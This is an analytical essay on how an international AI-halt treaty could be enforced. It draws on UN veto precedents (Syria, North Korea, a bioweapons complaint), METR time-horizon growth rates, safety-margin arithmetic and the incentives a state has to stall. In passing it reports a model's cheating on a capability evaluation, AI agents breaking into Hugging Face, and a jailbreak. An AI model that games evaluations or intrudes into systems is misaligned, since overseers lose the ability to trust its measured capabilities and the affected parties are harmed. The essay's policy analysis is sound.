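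Nebenzia said that Russia would not approve renewing the panel's mandate without a fundamental review of the sanctions, according to Jiji Press. He also said that the panel had "no added value" and merely played along with the West, China Daily (2024) reported. In *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain accused Russia of using its veto to silence an independent investigation into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself.

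Their explanation fits the timing. Weeks before the veto, the panel had said it was looking into reported arms transfers between Russia and North Korea (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). Russia's objections to the sanctions may still have been sincere, but the Council could have reviewed the sanctions while the panel continued its work. By ending the panel, Russia also ended an inquiry into its own conduct.

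The sanctions themselves stayed in force because they have no expiry date. To lift them, Russia would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia could end the monitoring with its veto because the monitoring, unlike the sanctions, needed a vote to continue.

In October 2024, less than six months after the panel closed, eleven governments announced a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, so the veto did not keep that subject from public view for long.

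The replacement team has no mandate from the Council. It depends on what its members' governments already know or choose to collect, whereas the Council had urged every UN member to give the panel information. The panel also included a Russian and a Chinese expert. Without them, the team can publish more freely, but Russia and China can more easily dismiss its reports as the work of their opponents.

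### The biological weapons complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can call a consultative meeting under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, claiming that Ukraine was doing military biological work in its laboratories with American support. UN disarmament officials had long said that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, according to The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*.

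Participants in the September consultative meeting in Geneva did not agree on whether the allegations had merit (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, 2022). On 24 October Russia sent the Security Council a formal complaint and a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would have reported by 30 November.

On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the draft; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten Council members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records their reasons. Russia said that its questions remained unanswered and that the Western countries were ignoring the Convention. China agreed that the questions remained unanswered and thought that a fair investigation could settle them. The American delegate said that her country and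 Ukraine had already refuted every allegation at Geneva, and Britain and France called the allegations unfounded.

The draft failed because it received only two of the nine votes it needed, not because the accused vetoed it. The three permanent members' votes would have blocked it only if seven of the abstaining countries had supported Russia. Explaining their abstentions, Mexico, Ireland and Albania said that Russia had not supplied credible evidence. Norway objected that the accuser had also drafted the terms of the inquiry, and Mexico said that nobody could investigate and report in twenty-eight days.

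This case also weakens the argument that the great powers need a veto to protect them from malicious complaints. The ordinary voting rule protected the United States from a weak complaint, though this was an easy test because many Council members were already hostile to Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. A great power that had fewer friends on the Council and faced a complaint with better evidence would have more reason to want a veto.

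No substitute inquiry followed. The Convention's members met that December and set up a working group on strengthening it, including its compliance provisions, but did not appoint anyone to examine Russia's claims. The Council had declined to investigate without ruling on whether the complaint was true, so Russia could go on repeating it.

### The four effects side by side

| | Syria | North Korea | Biological complaint |
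|---|---|---|---|
| Did a veto stop the inquiry from starting? | No, Russia supported it in 2015 | No, it began in 2009 | No, the draft lacked votes |
| Did a veto end it midway? | Yes, in November 2017 | Yes, from the end of April 2024 | It never began |
| Did a veto prevent a finding? | Not on Khan Shaykhun, but it delayed findings on other attacks | It ended official UN reporting on violations | No |
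| Did a veto prevent a penalty? | Yes, in the Security Council | Old sanctions remain, but Russia can block new ones | No |
| Time to a way round | 7 months to a new mandate, 19 to the start of work, 29 to the first report | Under 6 months to a new group, 13 to the first report | None found |
| What the substitute lacked | Syria's cooperation, and any penalty beyond lost rights | A UN mandate, and Russian and Chinese members | No substitute |

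The times are measured from when the original body ended. The North Korean group was faster partly because its members needed nobody else's consent, while the OPCW team needed a Conference vote, a budget and new staff. The two also did different work, and naming the unit that dropped a particular bomb takes more proof than describing an arms trade that several intelligence services have been watching.

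### How far do the cases fit the United States and China?

The United States and China, the governments most likely to face an order to halt AI development, both have Security Council vetoes. Syria and North Korea had to rely on Russia, which could have withdrawn its support at any time. If the inquiry or the penalty depended on the Council, Washington and Beijing could block it themselves, as Russia did in 2024 when it ended a panel that was investigating Russian arms deals.

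That is only one case, and Russia cast every deciding veto described here, joined by China only in February 2017. China abstained on the Japanese draft and the North Korea panel. These votes do not show how the United States or China would treat an inquiry into its own leading AI companies, where the commercial and military stakes would be far higher than in a dispute about an ally.

Russia's change of position may be the more useful warning. Russia voted to create the Syrian mechanism and let the North Korea panel run for fifteen years, then turned against each when the reports or inquiries became inconvenient. The same could happen to an AI assessor whose mandate expired every year. Both powers might agree to create it while no model is near the threshold, and one of them could then let it lapse after the first alarming test.

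Getting around a veto also depended on evidence that the accused state did not control. The OPCW team could work without Syria's help because there were victims, witnesses, soil samples and bomb fragments. The North Korea group could use satellite images and weapons recovered in Ukraine. An unreleased AI model leaves nothing comparable outside the company's computers. Outsiders might still estimate the size of a training run, but they could not judge the model's capabilities without access to it.

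Syria's opponents were also fortunate that the OPCW's Conference already existed and had no veto. MIRI's September 2025 draft would create a similar conference for AI, but under its November draft a finding of violation would need the votes of both the United States and China. Without such a forum, other governments would have to form their own group, as they did over North Korea. The United States helped lead the efforts on both Syria and North Korea, so a group of its allies could plausibly report on a Chinese model. It is less clear which governments would investigate an American model, or whose intelligence they would use.

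The vetoes in these cases did not cancel any existing obligation. Syria remained bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention after the mechanism closed, and the sanctions on North Korea still apply. A fixed ban on training above a certain amount of computation would also survive a veto, although it might lose its official inspectors. But if the duty to halt begins only with a finding, as it would under most capability thresholds, a state that blocks the inquiry has no duty to stop.

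## How do such delays compare with the speed of AI progress?

While governments argue about a finding against a state, its developers may keep training, so the harm from a delay depends on how much progress they make during it. Both MIRI drafts give a state five days to answer a concern, whereas nuclear findings against states that resisted took from ten months to about six years. At the pace that METR and others measured up to mid-2026, the length of task the best AI systems can complete grows by about 3% in five days. It would grow eightfold in a year and about five-hundredfold in three years, though the evidence for growth over such a long period is weak.

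### How fast time horizons have grown

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so researchers can summarize their growth as a doubling time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated it with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
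| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days using its older set of 170 tasks. The new set shortened this to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The 89-day figure may be too short for the years ahead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's tasks and found that those taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, when the best horizons rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

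Growth did not slow much afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the horizon at an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a doubling "roughly every four months".

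ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Four months is a reasonable central estimate of the recent doubling time.

### Is the pace still rising?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on computation and the scores of unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

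The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

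METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

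If time horizons sped up by the same factor as the index, their doubling time would fall from four months to about two, but nobody has measured such a change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. An international body that saw only public models would notice such a change late.

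The assessment also resembled a friendly threshold dispute. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it had not reached this threshold and invited METR to check. METR took eleven weeks and estimated a speedup of about two times. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

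### Turning a delay into growth

If the doubling time is T and development continues through a delay D, the measure doubles D/T times. It therefore grows by a factor of

2^(D/T).

For example, 30 days is about a quarter of a four-month doubling time, so the horizon grows by about 19% (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). The table applies the formula to delays from the drafts, METR's work and the nuclear cases.

| Delay | Length | T = 89 days | T = 4 months | T = 196 days |
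|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a concern (MIRI drafts) | 36 hours | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Clarifying it (MIRI drafts) | 5 days | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| One METR time-horizon evaluation | 2 weeks | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Longest wait for access under the 2015 Iran deal | 24 days | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Life of an emergency threshold change (MIRI drafts) | 30 days | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
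| One year | 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |
| First Iran finding, roughly | 3 years | About 5,000 | 512 | 48 |

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two days' work for one person, when a dispute begins. If time horizons double every four months, the best model's would reach 19 hours after a 30-day delay, 128 hours (over three working weeks) after a year, and about 8,200 hours (four years of one person's work) after three years.

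Scher and colleagues chose the response times in their draft with this speed in mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a clarification. They cut that to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may turn out to be too long. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or force if the timetable is set in hours and days. MIRI's September draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same time limits.

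Neither draft sets a deadline for the next stage, in which the council decides whether a violation took place. A state that answers every letter on time could still spend a year arguing before the council, a stage that accounted for much of the delay over Iran. The website draft also lets the agency extend its 30-day review of a planned training run as often as it likes. The developer has to wait during the review, so a slow one does not let capability grow.

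Developers improve their models in steps, which average growth rates don't show. A company may or may not finish a new model during a 30-day dispute.

### How large a safety margin would cover the delay?

Drafters can allow for delay by setting the halt threshold below the level they consider dangerous. If the threshold is lower by a factor of m, the time before a developer reaches the dangerous level is

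T × log₂(m).

Suppose governments agree that a model with a 160-hour time horizon, equal to four weeks' work for one person, would be dangerous, and set the halt threshold at 40 hours. Time horizons would have to double twice to get from the threshold to the dangerous level. That would take about six months if they double every 89 days, eight months if they double every four months, and about thirteen months if they double every 196 days.

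Everything between the crossing and the halt has to fit into those eight months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model's time horizon, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-week first test and a four-week re-test would leave six and a half months for access, argument, voting and checking that the developer has stopped. The quickest of the contested nuclear findings, North Korea's, took ten months, which would have exceeded the limit.

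Measurement error uses up part of the margin. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a fourfold margin shrinks to 1.7-fold and the eight months to just over three. The dispute over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating produced horizon estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours, a more than sixfold difference that exceeds the whole margin.

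A wider margin allows for longer delays but stops development much sooner. To absorb a three-year delay at a four-month doubling time, drafters would need a 512-fold margin. With a dangerous level of 160 hours, the threshold would be 19 minutes, between the levels of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The treaty would then have stopped development by early 2025 and ruled out every leading model since. MIRI's drafters accept a similar tradeoff with their low computation limit. Governments that wanted to keep today's products would have to make the procedure faster instead.

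### The IAEA's detection goals

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. The IAEA estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. It used these estimates to set goals for how quickly its inspectors should detect that material was missing.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
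| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

An AI treaty could borrow the method by treating T × log₂(m) as the conversion time. A finding would then be due within four months for a model at half the dangerous level, and within eight months for one at a quarter of it. Finke (2026) reasons similarly about withdrawal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the remaining members would need time to respond to a rival that was catching up.

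The nuclear goals cover only detection. In the first Iranian case, the finding took about three times as long as the longest goal. Uranium's conversion time depends on chemistry and equipment and changes slowly. The AI equivalent shortens each time a developer releases a better model, and shortens further if the doubling time falls, so an assessor would have to recalculate it after every major test.

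### Do other measures agree?

The formula does not apply to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, because the index does not grow by doubling. It has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate it would rise by 42 to 45 points during a three-year delay. That is about the difference between the scores of GPT-4 (125.8) and GPT-6 Astra (167), which OpenAI released in September 2026.

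Scores on some tests rise with hardly any warning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on 3 September. If a treaty had set its threshold at 50%, the best score would have gone from well below it to well above it in six weeks. Even a prompt procedure would have finished too late if it had started only when the score looked worrying.

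OpenAI's ratings of its models' cyberattack ability rose nearly as fast. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level, as a precaution. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra its first at "Critical", the next level up. That took seven months, less time than any of the contested nuclear findings. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI defines the levels itself and may have rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" before it reached that level.

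These measures overlap because they all depend on the same few companies' models. Still, a 30-day delay is usually short by each measure, and a one-year delay is long.

### Reasons to doubt the long extrapolations

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until the autumn. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Its November update has much longer and more open-ended tasks, but is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The three-year row in the table above therefore extends a trend far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

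METR fits an exponential curve because it describes the data much better than a straight line, and because METR has seen no sign of slowing. It also notes that a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential early on. The data cannot show when growth will slow, only that it had not slowed by the last reliable measurement.

Even a small change in the pace matters greatly over three years. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

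| Delay | Doublings get 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Doublings get 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 6.7 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 years | 107 | 512 | 3.8 million |

The 30-day row doesn't change, and the 12-month row changes little. The results in the three-year row differ by a factor of more than 30,000, and the last is meaningless as a forecast because it would correspond to tasks of about 30,000 working years. Drafters can plan around the first two rows, but for a three-year delay they can say only that the developers would probably be far past the threshold when the finding came.

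Some experts expect the pace to fall. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and computation, foresees appreciable slowing from 2027. One reason is that companies recently increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, from a small base. Once it makes up a large part of their total computation, they cannot keep multiplying it so quickly. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, a year's delay would allow 3.3-fold growth and three years 35-fold. A fourfold margin would then last fourteen months, long enough for a case as quick as North Korea's but far too short for one like Iran's.

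In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

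As a rough check on these figures, the type of curve that METR uses can be fitted through the two points for each month. This gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. At 80% reliability, the curves give about 13 minutes and 16 minutes, a doubling time of more than eighteen months. Two points are very few for such a fit, and the 80% values lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported. Still, the 80% result fits Naam's complaint, which concerns that level of reliability, and the 50% result suggests that the 50% horizon in real work is growing almost as fast as on the benchmarks.

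The disagreement matters most for the choice of threshold. Models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, because developers can train them on such tasks automatically. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Breaking into a computer system is easier to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, while running a research programme without human help takes more judgment. A delay that would be dangerous under a cyberattack threshold might therefore do less harm under a threshold on automated research.

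Others expect faster progress. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that forecasters moved their predictions earlier after METR's report, and puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. If AI took over much of its own development, the doubling time would keep falling, as in the right-hand column above.

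A longer time horizon is also not the same as greater danger. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work and mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. An eightfold longer horizon therefore does not mean eight times the risk. It might add very little risk, or it might enable a model to carry out an attack at which it had always failed.

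### What grows if the disputed run stops

The calculations so far assume that developers keep working. If the treaty's default rule stops the disputed run until the council decides, that model gains nothing from further training, but its measured abilities can still rise. Scher and colleagues point out that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test, so their technical body would track progress in elicitation.

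A rule that only limits the size of training runs would slow progress less than a full stop would. Finke assumes that AI would keep improving under such a limit through better data and algorithms. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a training run of a fixed size will perform as well after one year as a run 2.8 times as large does today, and after three years as well as one 23 times as large. The MIRI drafts restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason, although a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs.

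Developers in other countries may also continue their work. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so at the present pace an order binding only the United States would delay a capability's arrival anywhere in the world by about seven months, even if every American company obeyed it.

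## Why would a state stall, and what could others do meanwhile?

A government has reason to stall when the extra months of AI development are worth more to it than the trouble they cause. Let g be the value it puts on one more month of development, m the number of months that stalling wins, and c the cost of stalling, such as lost goodwill and favours owed to allies. Let P be the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that other states impose it. Stalling pays if

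g × m > c + P.

To be worthwhile, a stall therefore has to win more than (c + P) ÷ g months.

As an invented example, suppose a government values a month of development at $10 billion, expects stalling to cost it $20 billion, and sees a 30% chance of a $200 billion penalty, so P, the expected penalty, is $60 billion. Stalling is worthwhile only if it gains more than (20 + 60) ÷ 10 = 8 months. The government would comply if it could gain only six months, but would stall if it could gain ten, the time the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board took to make its finding against North Korea.

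| Invented case | g ($ billion a month) | c + P ($ billion) | Break-even stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 80 | 8 months |
| AI progresses twice as fast | 20 | 80 | 4 months |
| The government expects its rival to stall too | 13 | 50 | 3.8 months |
| The government fears its own AI system | 5 | 80 | 16 months |
| The penalty is 90% certain | 10 | 200 | 20 months |

Faster progress makes each month of development more valuable, but the penalty for stalling stays where the negotiators set it. A penalty that deters a six-month stall this year may not deter one next year.

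In the third case, the government thinks there is an even chance that its rival will stall when its own turn comes. If the rival would halt, another month of development adds $10 billion worth of lead. If the rival would stall, a government that halted would fall behind, so the month is worth more, say $16 billion, which makes the average $13 billion. The chance of a penalty also falls, in this example from 30% to 15%, because a rival that is stalling its own case is badly placed to lead sanctions. If a stall can win six months, two governments that trust each other will both comply and two that don't will both stall, even if the pairs are otherwise identical.

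Fear of the system, by contrast, makes stalling less attractive. Suppose the government thinks that each month of further development carries a 0.05% risk of a disaster that would cost it $10 trillion. The expected loss takes $5 billion off the monthly gain and doubles the break-even stall to 16 months. At a risk of 0.1% a month, stalling never pays.

Real governments do not calculate what months of research are worth, and the people who gain from a stall may not be the ones harmed by it. An AI company that lobbies for delay keeps much of the gain, while sanctions may hurt farmers or carmakers.

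### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States would probably be the first to choose between obeying a halt and stalling. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months, so if Washington obeyed and Chinese developers kept working below the threshold, they would catch up in that time. A ten-month stall would preserve the American lead for the whole dispute. China would be the finding's natural sponsor, since it would gain the most from it, and Washington would certainly point this out.

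In September 2026 President Trump rejected a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race" and that almost none supported formal talks with China on governing it.

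Chinese officials are reluctant for a different reason. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the same newspaper that they naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". American participants in the first official talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, similarly charged that Amodei's proposal was meant to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

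Each side also doubts what the other says about its aims. Chinese companies say they focus on applying AI in industry, and most of the insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted believed them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said some in Washington still suspected that this talk of applications might be cover for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in human-level AI and unaware of its risks, and said that China had not fallen behind by choice. The newspaper noted that in past negotiations Beijing had pleaded that it was behind and won concessions. An American government that shared these suspicions would expect China to stall, which is the third case in the table.

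On 21 September, 22 leaders signed a call for control of frontier AI that asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when capability thresholds are crossed. The United States and China did not sign, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

These statements are about slowing down in general. Neither government has said how it would respond to a finding under a treaty it had joined. A government willing to join would presumably have changed some of these views, but it would still have the same rival and the same companies.

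### Reasons to accept a halt

Fear has already moved both governments a little. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in Beijing and Washington led officials to explore reviving the talks before Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Some of the people building these systems are afraid of them too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He has a commercial interest in being seen as careful, but the warning reflects badly on his industry.

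Reciprocity is the other main reason to comply, and it works quickly because the American lead is short. If the United States stalled for ten months, Chinese developers seven months behind would cross the same threshold before the American case ended, and Beijing could then repeat every objection that Washington had made. A government that expected this would weigh the rival's stall against the benefits of its own. The effect would be weaker if the lead were several years, because the politicians who stalled would probably have left office before the rival crossed the threshold.

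The United States and China have made one substantive commitment on AI, the November 2024 agreement to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement is limited evidence that they would cooperate on a halt, since it did not require either country to give up any development.

Many people who want a slowdown reject a one-sided halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. thezvi replies that the American lead is large enough to make this a weaker objection than Amodei thinks, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. A proposal summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai would have laboratories in several countries stop together, with verification, because a laboratory that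 stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. A state that complied with a finding against it alone would be doing roughly what these writers reject, unless its rivals were under the same limit.

### Halts that came from inside

AI developers have stopped work quickly when their own government or management wanted it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order cited national security and gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

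Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company complained the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If an international body had sent the same letter with the same evidence, the American government could have raised every objection to test results described earlier, and many of them would have been fair.

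The case is an example of a fast halt, but it also shows the risk of abuse. The order came during a long dispute between the administration and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order, but an authority that can stop a company without giving reasons can also stop it for bad ones. The order also restricted only the use of finished models, so Anthropic could keep training others and gave up less than a halt threshold would require.

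On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month lead over China.

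Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would simply use its chips for later stages of training. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed.

OpenAI likewise halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In all these cases, whoever ordered the halt controlled the work and could end the halt at will. An international body would have neither power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

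Amodei also wants American law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would give the US government its own reason and power to stop a company, so complying with an international finding might only require it to enforce its own law. That seems the most likely way for a finding against an American developer to take effect within days.

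### What happens after detection

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, an arms-control analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that governments worried too much about detecting violations of arms agreements and too little about how they would respond. Exposure alone does not deter a government tempted to cheat. Such a government compares the gain from cheating with the loss it expects from other states' reactions, and it can influence those reactions, for instance by disputing the evidence. Iklé expected little from world opinion and thought the injured states had to be politically and militarily ready to respond.

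In the inequality above, perfect detection would change little if nobody were likely to impose the penalty. If the chance of a penalty in the starting case fell from 30% to 5%, P would be $10 billion, and a stall of just over three months would be profitable.

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would introduce conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. No inspector had to prove the violations, yet three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of Britain's. The nuclear cases also support Iklé's argument that detecting a violation does not ensure a response. The Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea until thirteen years after the finding against it.

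A dispute between great powers over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was also slow. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and no international body had the job of deciding who was right. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

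### Responses short of force

The fastest response is to publish the evidence. Under Article XIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may release detailed information if its Director-General thinks this is necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The accused power could presumably veto the release, but its rival would already have the same test results and might publish them itself, despite the draft's confidentiality rules. Publication might embarrass the accused power, but it might also show criminals what the model can do.

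It is unclear how much embarrassment matters. Finke assumes that states will not be able to switch off each other's chips, so he expects reputation to be their main reason to comply. He says reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which may not happen. A government that expected its AI to make it far richer and stronger than other states would have less reason to care what they thought.

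Sanctions can cost a great power more, although the strongest AI-specific one is already partly in use. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so threatening to do so would add little to P, while offering to relax the controls might do more. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China, which would rule out that offer. China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports, as it did with several rare earth metals in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. The two governments had agreed on a trade truce by June. This shows that economic pressure can change policy in Washington and Beijing within months, though a truce over tariffs required much less of them than stopping their leading AI companies would.

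Other states can also end their own restraint. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by another party's material breach may suspend the treaty between the two. Article 65 normally requires three months' notice. The stalling state can reply that no breach exists until there is a finding, so its stall also weakens the legal case for responding to it. A threat to resume training would be strong coming from the United States, whose companies are ahead, but a Chinese threat would carry little weight for the first seven months or so because China would be resuming from behind.

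Under the Scher draft, a state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tries to build superintelligence, it still risks sabotage or attack. A government that wants to keep developing AI therefore does better to stay in the agreement and stall than to leave lawfully. It could still threaten to leave unlawfully. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would lead to others, and other members might drop the case against it to prevent that.

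### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks on AI development, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The state that acts must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. It is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after an attack on its own territory, especially if it believed its developers were innocent.

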